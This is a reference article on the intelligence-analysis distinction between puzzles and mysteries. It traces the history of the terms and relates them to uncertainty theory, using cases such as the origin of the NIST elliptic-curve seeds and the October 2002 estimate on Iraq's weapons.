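# Puzzles and mysteries in intelligence and risk warning

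## Where the distinction came from

Intelligence analysts sort governments' questions into puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle already has a definite answer, and the right piece of information would settle it. The stock example is how many missiles the Soviet Union had. A mystery is about something future and contingent, so no information available now could settle it. Whether a shaky president will still hold office next year is a mystery, even to the president. The terms became standard in American intelligence after the Cold War. An older version used "secrets" instead of "puzzles", though the two words do not mean quite the same thing.

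### Collection, analysis, estimates and warning

The two main jobs of intelligence agencies are collection and analysis. Collection means obtaining information, for example by stealing documents, intercepting radio traffic, taking satellite pictures or reading foreign newspapers. Analysis means interpreting that information for people who have decisions to make. Gregory Treverton, in *Intelligence for an Age of Terror* (2009), describes how the United States kept the two apart. It organised collection by source: the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran the spies, the National Security Agency intercepted signals, and a third agency handled imagery. Analysts worked in separate offices at the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department.

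In *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996), Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, described to a government commission how he used current and estimative intelligence. Current intelligence, which is close to news, came each morning as a book of reports with a two-page summary at the front. He had about five minutes to read the summary if the phone did not ring. Estimative intelligence meant setting aside a half-hour or an hour for a subject such as the North Korean economy, with the analysts in the room so that he could question them closely.

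An estimate, in this sense, is a formal judgement on a question that the evidence does not settle. The most formal is the National Intelligence Estimate, which the National Intelligence Council prepares for the president and other senior officials, drawing on all the agencies. In the early 2000s the council had a chairman, a vice chairman and twelve national intelligence officers, among them former ambassadors, academics and retired generals. Treverton (2018), a former chairman, recalled that its estimates were usually attempts to look into the future. Nye, who chaired the council from 1993 to 1995, wrote that estimative intelligence "starts with the available facts, but then it trespasses into the unknown and unknowable" (quoted in Pielke, *The Politicization of Intelligence*).

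Warning means telling officials about a threat early enough for them to act. An agency can give correct warning of a general threat (strategic warning) but fail to warn of a specific attack (tactical warning). Fishbein and Treverton (2004) recount in *Making Sense of Transnational Threats* that American intelligence gave increasingly urgent strategic warning of terrorism in the summer of 2001, but no tactical warning of particular attacks at home. It also could not follow the hijackers in and out of the country.

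Failures of warning usually lead to an official or scholarly post-mortem on why nobody foresaw or prevented the disaster. India's nuclear tests of May 1998 surprised Washington, and George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, immediately asked Admiral David Jeremiah to find out why. According to Treverton's *Reshaping National Intelligence for an Age of Information* (2001), Jeremiah found clear gaps in collection. The United States apparently had no spy in India, and only one imagery analyst was working full-time on the Indian nuclear programme. But Treverton thought the crucial failing was that officials had, in Jeremiah's words, "acted as if the BJP would behave as we behave". The BJP, the Hindu nationalist party that had just returned to power, had announced in its party programme that it would take up the nuclear option.

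### Secrets and mysteries

The idea that some questions have no answer yet predates the 1990s. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who directed the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, discussed such questions in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. He imagined an officer briefing his superiors on a foreign airfield, and he sorted the officer's statements into three kinds. The first gives the airfield's position, which is known because a reconnaissance aircraft has photographed it from a precisely known point. The second, that the airfield is military, is an estimate of something knowable. The evidence is strong, since the only aircraft on the field are military ones, but the officer cannot be sure. The third is that the other country will probably lengthen the runways. Kent wrote that this may be something "no man alive can know", since the other side may not have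 decided.

That third statement is a mystery, though Kent did not call it one, and he still let the officer choose between "possible" and "probably". According to *Beacon and Warning*, a history of his office in the Texas National Security Review, Kent believed that even geopolitics was inherently knowable and wanted a science of prediction, but his office's forecasting record was decidedly mixed. An early critic, Willmoore Kendall, reviewed Kent's first book on intelligence. According to War on the Rocks, he described Kent's method of gathering all the available facts and then deriving the estimate from them as "crassly empirical".

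In September 1991, the Senate Intelligence Committee held hearings on Robert Gates, a former CIA analyst whom President Bush had nominated to run the agency. Gates told the senators that secrets are "ultimately knowable, stealable", meaning that they exist and a spy can go after them. "Mysteries," he said, "are those things where nobody knows what the answer is." The Los Angeles Times reported the exchange in *CIA Nominee Says Mysteries Upstage Secrets* and added that secrets belong to the agency's spies and mysteries mostly to its analysts, so the distinction began as a remark about who at the CIA should do what.

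Gates also thought that mysteries were growing "geometrically" and that secrets were declining just as fast. It is hard to see how anyone would count either, but the claim was a reasonable description of how officials' requests had changed. They had started asking fewer questions about the inner workings of the Kremlin and requesting more political and economic forecasts.

The distinction does not appear in the prepared text that Gates (1991) read on September 16, *Opening Statement for Testimony Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. He must have introduced it later that week, perhaps in answer to a question. It is unclear whether he coined it. He had spent much of a 25-year career in and around the CIA and could easily have picked it up there. Either way, he was using it three years before the articles that people now cite for it.

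### Why the collapse of the Soviet Union brought it out

For four decades, the Soviet Union was the overwhelming target of American intelligence. *Paradigm Shift* (Scott, 1993), a study for the US Army War College, described the intelligence community's main job as to "know" the Soviet Union. The most pressing questions were about weapons. *Risks and Riddles* (Treverton, 2007), an essay in Smithsonian magazine, lists them: how many missiles the Soviet Union had, where they were, how far they could travel and how accurate they were. Each question already had an answer, whether or not anyone in Washington knew it. An analyst could treat Soviet military strength as a total, built up item by item from the number and quality of units and weapons.

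Collection suited this work very well. The United States spent billions of dollars on satellites and other systems that could photograph Soviet territory, and it intercepted telemetry, the data that a missile radios back during a test flight. The answers were usually still useful if they came late, so a slow and expensive system could be worth its cost. The intelligence agencies were organized around this task, and each asked what its own source could add to what was known about one country. In 1998, seven years after the Soviet Union collapsed, the intelligence budget was still $26.7 billion.

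This equipment was little help with the questions of 1991. Satellites could count missile silos, but whether the Soviet republics would hold together, and who would govern Russia, depended on decisions and disputes still to come. The CIA's staff were also poorly suited to these questions, because its Soviet specialists had mostly learned to estimate military capabilities. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the agency and an admirer of Gates, told the Los Angeles Times that it would be badly short of people with the languages and local knowledge to judge politics in the individual republics. Senator Bill Bradley, who doubted that Gates was right for the job, complained that the nominee had no idea what intelligence should be once "you're not just counting nuclear warheads". Gates admitted that he had thought the collapse of Soviet communism "unthinkable".

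Nye gave the commission an example of how politics could upset a technical estimate. Looking only at Iran's own facilities and skills, an analyst might have estimated that Iran would need about ten years to build a nuclear weapon. But the break-up of the Soviet Union had put nuclear material and trained people within reach of black markets, and a purchase could shorten that time sharply. The ten-year estimate was a projection from facts that someone could collect, whereas whether Iran would make such a purchase was a different kind of question.

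This story calls for a little caution, first because the people telling it had a stake in it. In his opening statement, Gates warned that the CIA had to change or face irrelevance and growing calls for its dismantlement. A year or so later, as director, he gave Time an interview titled *We See a World of More, Not Fewer Mysteries*, in which the interviewer asked why a smaller threat did not mean a smaller intelligence budget. A growing number of mysteries would be a convenient answer, though Gates replied that his job was to estimate the cost of the work others asked of him, and that the agencies had already lost billions. Second, his remedy fits awkwardly with his diagnosis. He wanted to "dramatically expand" the recruitment of human spies, but by his own definition spies are for collecting secrets. He could have replied that a leader's present intentions are a secret worth stealing, even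 if they do not determine what the leader eventually does.

The second reason is that the Cold War had plenty of mysteries of its own, as Treverton himself says. On September 19, 1962, the intelligence agencies issued an estimate of the Soviet military buildup in Cuba that missed the deployment of offensive missiles. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent 1964) re-examines the failure. Photographs could show whether the missiles were there, and in October they did, but the agencies also had to judge what Khrushchev would risk. Around 1991 the proportion of mysteries changed, and the agencies lost the one big counting job that had made that proportion easy to ignore.

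### From secrets to puzzles

Nye took up the distinction in *Peering into the Future*, published in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 1994, while he was chairing the National Intelligence Council. In his testimony two years later, he said that he and "others" had made the distinction before. His example of a secret was the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile, and his example of a mystery was whether Boris Yeltsin would be in power in a year. Stealing can't resolve the mystery because "the people you're stealing from don't know the answer, either".

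He therefore warned that an agency that prizes stolen material will neglect the open sources on which good analysis of mysteries largely depends. The agencies, he said, often held a few very good pieces of a jigsaw but could not see the picture on the box, which journalists and scholars could have shown them. He guessed that clandestine sources would supply perhaps 90 percent of what mattered on North Korea, but perhaps 10 percent on AIDS or the environment. He also wanted several teams to work on the same mystery, because they leaned in different directions. He reckoned that in about eight cases out of ten, the State Department's analysts came out hopeful, the Pentagon's gloomy and the CIA's in between. Some duplication was affordable, since analysis took less than a tenth of the intelligence budget.

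Treverton had been vice chairman of the same council, where he managed the production of estimates. His version came out in the fall of 1994, a few months after Nye's, in "Estimating Beyond the Cold War," an article in the Defense Intelligence Journal. He has been open about Nye's article, which the notes to his 2009 book list directly after his own.

Treverton replaced "secret" with "puzzle", probably in the 1994 article, since he cites that one for his version of the distinction. He was certainly using the new word by December 2001, when he adapted part of his book on reshaping intelligence for an article in The Christian Science Monitor, *In our new world, the spy business must change*. He wrote there that puzzles had been the stock-in-trade of Cold War intelligence.

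Replacing "secret" with "puzzle" widened the category to include questions whose answers nobody is hiding. Treverton's essay for Smithsonian gives the example of an oil field, which holds a certain amount of oil whether or not anyone has measured it. The Soviet economy is a harder case. In the 1950s the basic figures either did not exist or were suspect, and because officials in Moscow set prices by decree, there was no sound way to calculate national output from those prices. A spy could not simply have stolen the number. The CIA's analysts took Soviet goods apart, priced them by Western standards, and pieced together the quantities from published sources and, later, from intercepted conversations and photographs of factories. "Puzzle" describes what they were after better than "secret" does, at least once the analysts have agreed on whose prices to use.

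Treverton kept the older word, "secret", for something narrower, a piece of hidden information that helps solve a puzzle. Some secrets lose their value quickly, as a foreign government's negotiating position does once the other side has heard it in the talks. Others stay useful, such as new details about how the Iraqi army was organised.

Replacing the word "secret" with "puzzle" obscures the fact that people who keep secrets actively work against discovery. Before its 1998 nuclear tests, India had learned what the United States looked for in satellite images and had some idea of when the satellites passed overhead, so it kept the test site in a constant state of readiness so that the images would show nothing new. An analyst who thinks only about missing information may forget that an adversary may also be supplying false information.

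Treverton also took a stricter view of what analysts can do with a mystery. In 1996 Nye spoke of "the solution to a mystery", most of it lying in open sources, and the commission's chairman spoke of solving mysteries as though this were ordinary work. In the 2001 article Treverton said only that a mystery can be illuminated, and he put "solved" in quotation marks. By 2007 he wrote that a mystery can only be framed, meaning that an analyst can identify the main factors and give some sense of how they might interact. That claim is much stronger than Gates's remark that nobody knows the answer, and it does not follow from it, because an analyst who does not know the answer can still judge how likely it is, as Kent's officer did by saying "probably".

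In 2004 Fishbein and Treverton called puzzles and mysteries "familiar terminology" in intelligence studies. Few people outside the field had heard of the distinction until January 2007, when the New Yorker published "Open Secrets", an article by Malcolm Gladwell that applied it to the collapse of the energy company Enron. Within days a blogger wrote in *Puzzles and Mysteries* (2007) that the article was "being blogged all over". *The 'Mystery' of Enron*, in Accounting Today, noted links to it from tax and legal blogs, the gossip site Gawker and a sports column at ESPN. People who repeated the distinction also repeated Gladwell's examples, that Osama bin Laden's whereabouts were a puzzle and that what would happen in Iraq after the fall of Saddam Hussein was a mystery.

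Gladwell introduced the idea as a distinction that Treverton had "famously" made, and most readers met it in that sentence, which didn't mention Gates or Nye. Treverton's Smithsonian essay came out later the same year and discussed Gladwell's article, which tied the idea more firmly to Treverton's name. Treverton himself claimed less credit in his foreword to Moore's *Sensemaking* (2011), where he wrote that "I and others" had divided intelligence problems this way, "or variants of those words".

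## What makes a question a puzzle or a mystery

In his essay for Smithsonian magazine, Treverton describes five differences between puzzles and mysteries, and he writes as though the five always occur together. They often don't, so anyone sorting questions into puzzles and mysteries has to decide which difference to sort by.

### Five tests that come apart

The most basic test is whether an answer exists now. In Treverton's energy example, the amount of oil in a field is a puzzle because it is fixed, while how much the wells will eventually yield is a mystery because it depends on the price of oil. Costlier recovery methods are worth using only when oil is expensive. The wider energy supply is even harder to forecast, since it also depends on economic growth, new discoveries and the cost of alternatives.

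Treverton also writes that puzzle-solvers lack information, while mysteries often arise from too much of it. His main example is the plan for the attacks of September 11, 2001. FBI agents in Minneapolis and Phoenix sent warnings that nobody pursued, because the agencies were facing so many other threat scenarios, and he concludes that the plan was a mystery until the hijackers boarded their planes. But the hijackers already knew the plan, and an informer or a tapped telephone might have revealed it. Although it was still uncertain whether the plan would work, the question of what it was had a definite answer, which makes it a puzzle. The agencies already had some of the relevant information in their files, mixed with a great deal of information about other things.

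*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes the same problem of too much information without tying it to mysteries. It gives the example of soldiers who need to know where the enemy will attack. They look for signs such as tanks and radio transmissions, then piece them together. The guide adds that drones, satellites, cameras and open sources now produce more data than millions of analysts could get through. The extra data makes the answer harder to find, but the answer is still in there. Information can also be scarce when the question is a mystery. Outsiders know very little about how North Korea's leaders make decisions, and what those leaders will do in five years is not yet settled either.

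Treverton's medical example has a similar problem. He calls healthcare "largely a mystery", partly because tests are imperfect, and he describes doctors as raising or lowering the probability of disease as results come in. But a patient being tested either has the disease or does not, so the doctor is working on a puzzle with poor evidence. Whether high blood pressure will lead to heart disease in ten years is a mystery, because the answer depends partly on what the patient does in the meantime.

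According to Treverton, a missing piece of a puzzle usually keeps its value. This is true for slow-moving things such as missile forces, but not for fugitives. The question of where Osama bin Laden was sleeping had a definite answer every night, but an address was of little use once he had left it. Some of the information that helps with mysteries, however, stays useful for decades, such as a record of how a ruling party has handled the deaths of its leaders.

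Another difference is whether the threat adapts to the defences against it. In *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008), a report for the research organisation RAND, Treverton and Bryan Gabbard write that analysts could safely treat the Soviet build-up as largely independent of American actions. They quote a defense secretary's observation that the Soviets built up both when the United States did and when it slowed down. Terrorists, by contrast, look for gaps in defences. The September 11 hijackers chose aircraft because they had found weaknesses in aviation security, so even the capabilities of such a group depend partly on what its opponents do.

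Yet Treverton and Gabbard also put terrorists among the complex puzzles, as adversaries who are as secretive as the Soviet Union but quicker to adapt. They are right to classify terrorists both ways. What weapons and plans a terrorist group has today is a puzzle, but the answer will soon be out of date because the group adapts. Adaptation alone does not make a question a mystery. India hid its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests by adapting to American satellites, and whether a test was ready was still a puzzle. A question can also be a mystery when no adversary is adapting, since no one can say when the next big earthquake will come.

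Treverton's remaining difference is in how success is measured. Police can count the suspects they arrest and the criminals they help to convict. Counterterrorism aims to prevent attacks, and when none comes, the reason may be good prevention, luck, or a threat that was smaller than people thought. He considers the scarcity of arrests a main reason why counterterrorism was not a prominent FBI mission before 2001. But this difficulty comes from the goal of prevention, and not every mystery has it. Whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in a year was a mystery, yet a year later anyone could check who had been right. Researchers score forecasts the same way.

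People who solve a puzzle sometimes never get confirmation of their answer. An agency that concludes that a country has no secret laboratory, for example, may never learn whether it was right. Dstl defines a puzzle as having an answer "that we can check", which would exclude this case even though the question has a definite answer.

Only one of these differences, whether an answer exists, can define puzzles and mysteries. The others describe the conditions under which analysts work. Knowing those conditions helps a manager decide whether to buy another satellite or hire more people to read what the existing ones send back, but that decision doesn't depend on whether the question is a puzzle.

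### Intentions, beliefs and the undecided leader

It is harder to say whether an answer exists when it would have to be inside somebody's head. In 2004 a British Committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Butler reported on the intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, mainly Iraq's. Paragraph 51 of its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) distinguishes secrets from mysteries. The committee considered an enemy's intentions and order of battle (what forces he has and how they are organised) knowable, even if they are unknown. But it wrote that what a leader truly believes, or how he would react in certain circumstances, "cannot be known, but can only be judged".

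The committee gave no reason for classing intentions as puzzles and beliefs as mysteries, although both are present states of mind. Perhaps its members thought that intentions leave more evidence. A leader who intends to invade has to tell his generals, who issue orders and move fuel, but he can keep a belief to himself for life. Beliefs are therefore harder to discover, but they are still puzzles, because a private diary or a recording of the leader talking to his brother would be strong evidence of what he believes. There may be no such evidence of how he would react to something that hasn't happened, because he may never have thought about it. So the committee's mysteries include both a present fact that is very difficult to discover and a future event that is not yet determined.

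Treverton and Gabbard's RAND report puts questions about people, including "national intent, or group intentions and plans", at the mystery end of its scale, while puzzles typically concern things such as weapons and munitions. They reason that judgements about human behaviour are less certain than answers in science and engineering. This is a fair generalisation, but the subject of a question is a poor guide to whether it has an answer. An agent can answer a question about people by photographing a written plan of attack, while some questions about the physical world, such as the date of the next earthquake, cannot be answered.

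Suppose the leader has not made up his mind. Treverton and Gabbard sort information by what adversaries know: the things they hide, the things they don't mind others knowing, and the things they do not know themselves. An undecided leader's eventual choice belongs in the third group, so spies cannot steal it, as Nye had already pointed out. Whether he has decided is still a puzzle, because it has an answer, no, that an agent close to him could report. Whether he will attack is a mystery. It would be one even if he had decided, since he could change his mind or his generals could refuse, although the analyst would then have much less to guess at.

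Analysts have practical reasons to keep these two questions apart. Threats, offers and reassurances may still sway an undecided leader, so whether he attacks depends partly on what his opponents do next. An agency ordered to discover a leader's intention will also tend to find one, even if he has not formed one. The Committee of Privy Counsellors warned of constant pressure to create an "internally consistent and intellectually satisfying picture", and a report that a leader is undecided does not provide one. The soldiers in Dstl's example face the same difficulty, because they can infer from tanks and radio traffic where the enemy will attack only if the enemy has already chosen a place.

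### How much of a question is a puzzle?

Information theory can make the distinction exact. Its measure of uncertainty is entropy, which two researchers on judgement, Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, also use when they map how people think about chance. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For a question with two possible outcomes, entropy runs from 0 bits, when the outcome is certain, to 1 bit, when the two are equally likely.

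Let Y be the outcome that the analyst wants to know, and let X stand for all the relevant facts that exist now and that someone could collect. Then

H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

The total uncertainty about the outcome, H(Y), has two parts. The mutual information, I(X;Y), is the part that learning X would remove on average, and H(Y|X) is the part that would remain. Collecting the right facts removes all the uncertainty in a puzzle, but some remains in a mystery however good the collection is.

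The following example is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A state has a secret weapon with probability 0.5. It will attack its neighbour with probability 0.6 if it has the weapon and 0.2 if it does not. For simplicity, the weapon is the only fact that anyone could collect. The overall probability of an attack is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

so the uncertainty about the attack is

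H(Y) = −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.97 bits

A spy now finds out whether the weapon exists. If it does, the probability of attack becomes 0.6 and the uncertainty is 0.97 bits. If it does not, the probability becomes 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.72 bits. The two cases are equally likely, so the average remaining uncertainty, H(Y|X), is about 0.85 bits. Learning the secret therefore removes, on average, 0.12 of the original 0.97 bits, or about 13 percent.

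Solving the puzzle completely therefore leaves most of the mystery in place. A spy who discovers the weapon leaves the analyst exactly as uncertain as before, and all of the reduction in uncertainty comes from the case in which there is no weapon. This is because entropy measures only how far a question is from settled, and odds of 60 to 40 are as unsettled as odds of 40 to 60. A defence minister would still care a great deal about the change from one to the other, and might mobilise the army because of it, so a secret can be well worth stealing even when it does little to settle the question.

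With other numbers, the example becomes a pure puzzle or a pure mystery. If the state attacks whenever it has the weapon and never otherwise, the spy's report removes all the uncertainty, because whether the state attacks depends only on whether it has the weapon. If the chance of attack is 0.4 with or without the weapon, the report removes none. The example assumes that someone can put a number on the chance of an attack, which Treverton's strict view of mysteries seems to rule out.

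### Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty

Engineers and statisticians make a similar distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough, and aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the person building a model sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees no such possibility.

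Fox and Ulkumen give the example of an urn that contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Before anyone draws a ball, the uncertainty about its colour is aleatory. Once the experimenter has drawn one and is hiding it, the uncertainty is epistemic. The odds are the same in both cases, but only after the draw could someone find out the colour by looking at the ball.

People respond to this difference from an early age. In an experiment that Fox and Ulkumen describe, Robinson and colleagues asked children aged four to six to predict whether an orange or a green block would come out of a bag, by placing trays under doors of the two colours. Most children put a tray under each door before the draw, but chose a single door when the experimenter had already taken a block and not shown it. Adults prefer to guess the roll of a die before it happens rather than after. They also tend to word the two kinds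 of uncertainty differently. "I am 90 percent sure" usually expresses doubt about one's own knowledge, whereas "there is a 90 percent chance" usually expresses doubt about how events will turn out.

Puzzles roughly correspond to epistemic uncertainty and mysteries to aleatory uncertainty. *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2019), a blog post on law and forensic science, quotes a Royal Society journal article's statement that aleatory uncertainty "generally relates to future events". The match is not exact, because some of an analyst's uncertainty about a mystery may come from knowing too little about its causes. That part is epistemic, like the 13 percent in the example above, even though the outcome has not been determined.

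The distinction between puzzles and mysteries also differs from the one between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in how it treats lost facts. If the witnesses to an event are dead and the files have burned, a modeller may see no way to learn more about it, and the uncertainty is then aleatory by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition. But the question is still a puzzle because something definite happened, even if nobody will ever find out what.

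Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen attach more importance to another point, which is that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. Suppose that the state in the example has two neighbours, that it attacks each of them with the probabilities given above, and that the two attacks are independent once the facts about the weapon are fixed. The chance that it attacks both is

0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.20

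An analyst who multiplied 0.4 by 0.4 would get 0.16, which is too low because both attacks depend on the same unknown fact. For the same reason, an agency that is wrong about one important fact can get a dozen forecasts wrong together.

### If the future is already fixed

A determinist may object that there are no mysteries at all. If the present state of the world fixes everything that will happen, the question of whether a shaky president survives the year already has an answer, and a complete enough description of the country, including every brain cell in it, would reveal it. In the formula, H(Y|X) is zero for every question if X is the entire state of the world.

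That is correct as mathematics, but X covers only facts that someone could collect, and nobody can collect the state of every brain in a country. The determinist's answer is also harder to find than a puzzle's. A photograph can show a missile in its silo, and past events leave files and memories, but a future event has left no traces, so an investigator has to calculate it from its causes. Where many people are reacting to one another, small errors in the starting facts can soon ruin the calculation. Some questions about the future are still puzzles, such as the date of an eclipse, because astronomers can calculate the next century's eclipses from what they know today.

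A drawback of this reply is that the boundary may move as what people can collect and calculate changes. Nuclear engineers have met a practical version of the problem. *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2013) concerns an American programme that estimates safety margins in ageing reactors to help decide how long they can keep running. According to a fuller report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the underlying model and almost all of its inputs are deterministic, which makes it hard to say which uncertainties are due to chance. Some engineers hold that this ambiguity is unimportant as long as it does not affect decisions. The laboratory's analysts set out to test that by classifying the same uncertainties in different ways.

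Reviewers for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, were more doubtful still. They objected that, in a method for estimating earthquake hazards, the amount of epistemic uncertainty depended on which models the analyst chose. They asked whether decision makers needed to separate it from other uncertainty at all.

Intelligence agencies need the distinction because they have to decide what to spend on collection. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend it on similar, practical grounds, since it makes clear which uncertainties could shrink. An agency can use the distinction this way without taking a view on whether the universe is deterministic. But it must accept that its classification reflects the methods it knows about, and that a new method may prove the classification wrong.

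### Questions that mix the two

A more ordinary complaint is that hardly any real question is purely a puzzle or purely a mystery. Fox and Ulkumen begin with President Obama's decision, on April 29, 2011, to raid a compound in Pakistan where bin Laden might be living. Obama later called bin Laden's presence there "a 55/45 situation". His presence was a puzzle, since he was either there or not, but whether the raid would succeed was largely a mystery, because it depended on how the equipment, troops and defenders performed.

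Whether the raid would get bin Laden was both a puzzle and a mystery. If the chance that he was there was 0.55, and p is the chance of success given that he was there, the overall chance was 0.55 × p. A clear photograph of him in the courtyard would have raised the 0.55 close to 1 but barely changed p.

The two kinds of uncertainty can also be hard to separate. An engineer who designs a tall building treats the wind as random, but she uses past records to estimate how strong it is likely to be, and better records would improve the estimate. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) describe the engineer's position as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". An analyst who gives a 60 percent chance of attack has a worse version of the same problem, because the engineer may have decades of wind measurements while the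 analyst may have only four or five earlier crises, some under a different leader.

Treverton and Gabbard sensibly allow for mixtures by speaking of a continuum, but it is often more useful to divide a question until each part is clearly a puzzle or a mystery. "Will the state attack?" includes the puzzle "Does it have the weapon?", and the rest is a mystery. The labels do the most harm when people apply them to the undivided question. Officials who hear that an attack is a mystery may not look for the weapon, and those who hear that it is a puzzle may expect a spy's report to settle whether the state will attack.

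### Eight questions sorted

The table below sorts eight questions by whether an answer existed when someone asked. Some of them continue the examples above.

| Question | Did an answer exist? | What could settle it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the hijackers planning? (August 2001) | Yes, and the hijackers knew it | An informer, or an analyst who connected the warnings | Puzzle, though Treverton disagrees |
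| Is bin Laden in the compound? (April 2011) | Yes | A clear sighting | Puzzle |
| Will the raid on the compound go well? | No | Only the raid | Mystery |
| How much oil will this field produce? | No | Only time, since output depends on future prices | Mystery |
| Has the leader decided to attack? | Yes, even if the answer is "not yet" | An agent close to him | Puzzle |
| What does the leader truly believe? | Yes, if he has a settled belief | Perhaps a diary or a candid conversation | Puzzle, though Butler's committee disagrees |
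| How would he react to an ultimatum that nobody has sent? | Usually not | Sending it | Mystery |
| Where did the elliptic-curve seeds come from? | Yes, since 1997–98 | A procedure that reproduces them | Puzzle |

For many years, it looked as if nobody would ever learn where the elliptic-curve seeds came from. Elliptic curves are a mathematical basis for the digital signatures that secure much of the web. In 2000 the American standards agency, NIST, published a set of recommended curves. For each one, a standard function scrambled an arbitrary number, called a seed, and the result fixed part of the curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried seed after seed until one gave a curve it knew how to break.

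Ordinary collection did not find the answer. *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* reports that Weis asked NIST for its records under freedom of information law, and that the agency replied in September 2019 that it had none. The best lead was a recollection that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and had forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023. Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* reported a $12,000 prize for recovering the sentence and called the affair a "cryptographic mystery".

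In October 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic gave the problem to an internal research version of its model, Claude. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the joke sentence and that the model found the answer in under 30 minutes. Leaving the sentence out may have helped, because the story about it was wrong.

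Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that someone had started an ordinary random number generator with the time on a computer's clock, taken its output twenty bytes at a time, and tried each piece as a seed until one gave an acceptable curve. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock time was 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd the generator produced. Valsorda, who had announced the prize, wrote his own version of the procedure and confirmed the result.

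The answer also rules out the most specific suspicion about the NSA. Two cryptographers had described a way to aim for a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it required about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, or around a thousand billion billion possibilities. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 30 bits, or about a billion possibilities, even if it had picked its clock times dishonestly.

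The origin of the seeds had been a settled fact since 1997 and 1998, although the headlines called it a mystery. Solving it required no new collection, because the seeds had been public since 2000 and people had been testing them against the wrong idea. The case also shows a weakness in defining uncertainty by what a modeller can foresee. After Solinas died, a reasonable person could have seen no way to learn more and, under that definition, would have had to call the uncertainty aleatory. Three years later, someone removed most of it in half an hour.

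A smaller remaining puzzle is why NIST published only about half of the valid seeds the procedure yields. Valsorda could not find the rule, or perhaps the bug, that eliminated the rest.

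## Two disputed cases, Iraq's weapons and Enron

Treverton has classed the question of whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as both a puzzle and a mystery. His RAND report with Gabbard uses it as its example of a puzzle, because the United States could have answered it with information that "in principle was available". In his Smithsonian magazine essay, he writes that the question seemed a perfect puzzle, and that American intelligence treated it as one and got it wrong. If the agencies had treated it as a mystery, he suggests, they might have paid less attention to technical details and more to Saddam Hussein's thinking. They might have asked whether Saddam feared his local enemies more than the United States, and whether that fear could lead him to boast of weapons he did not have.

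The government took a long time to clear the RAND report for publication, so Treverton may well have written it before the essay, even though the essay came out in 2007 and the report in 2008. The publication dates therefore don't show that he changed his mind.

The RAND report is right to class Iraq's weapons as a puzzle if a puzzle is a question that has an answer, since in 2002 Iraq either had the weapons or did not. The essay is more interesting as a claim about method. It implies that analysts would have come closer to solving the puzzle if they had treated it as a mystery.

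### The October 2002 estimate

The agencies wrote their main assessment in a hurry. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a Senate Intelligence Committee report, committee members asked for the assessment in September 2002, during a debate about military action. The agencies had never produced a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and their last thorough joint assessment was from December 2000.

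*Key Judgments* (2002), the summary of the estimate, begins with the judgement that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes in defiance of the United Nations. The agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade "if left unchecked". They believed they were seeing only part of the effort because Iraq hid it so well, and they admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects. They still estimated quantities. Kerr's *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD* quotes their view that Iraq had probably stocked a few hundred metric tons of chemical agents.

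Most of the evidence was indirect. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for ordinary rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants rested mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA did not interview until after the invasion. For chemical weapons, analysts relied heavily on satellite pictures of tanker trucks at depots. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme, but no agency dissented from the view that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

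The estimate covered both puzzles and mysteries, and the agencies stated how confident they were in each judgement.

| Judgement | Confidence | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | High | Puzzle | Wrong |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's range limit | High | Puzzle | Right about some missiles |
| Iraq does not yet have a nuclear weapon | Moderate | Puzzle | Right |
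| Iraq will probably have one within the decade, if left unchecked | Moderate | Mystery | Nobody can say, because of the invasion |
| When Saddam would use his weapons | Low | Mystery | He had none to use |

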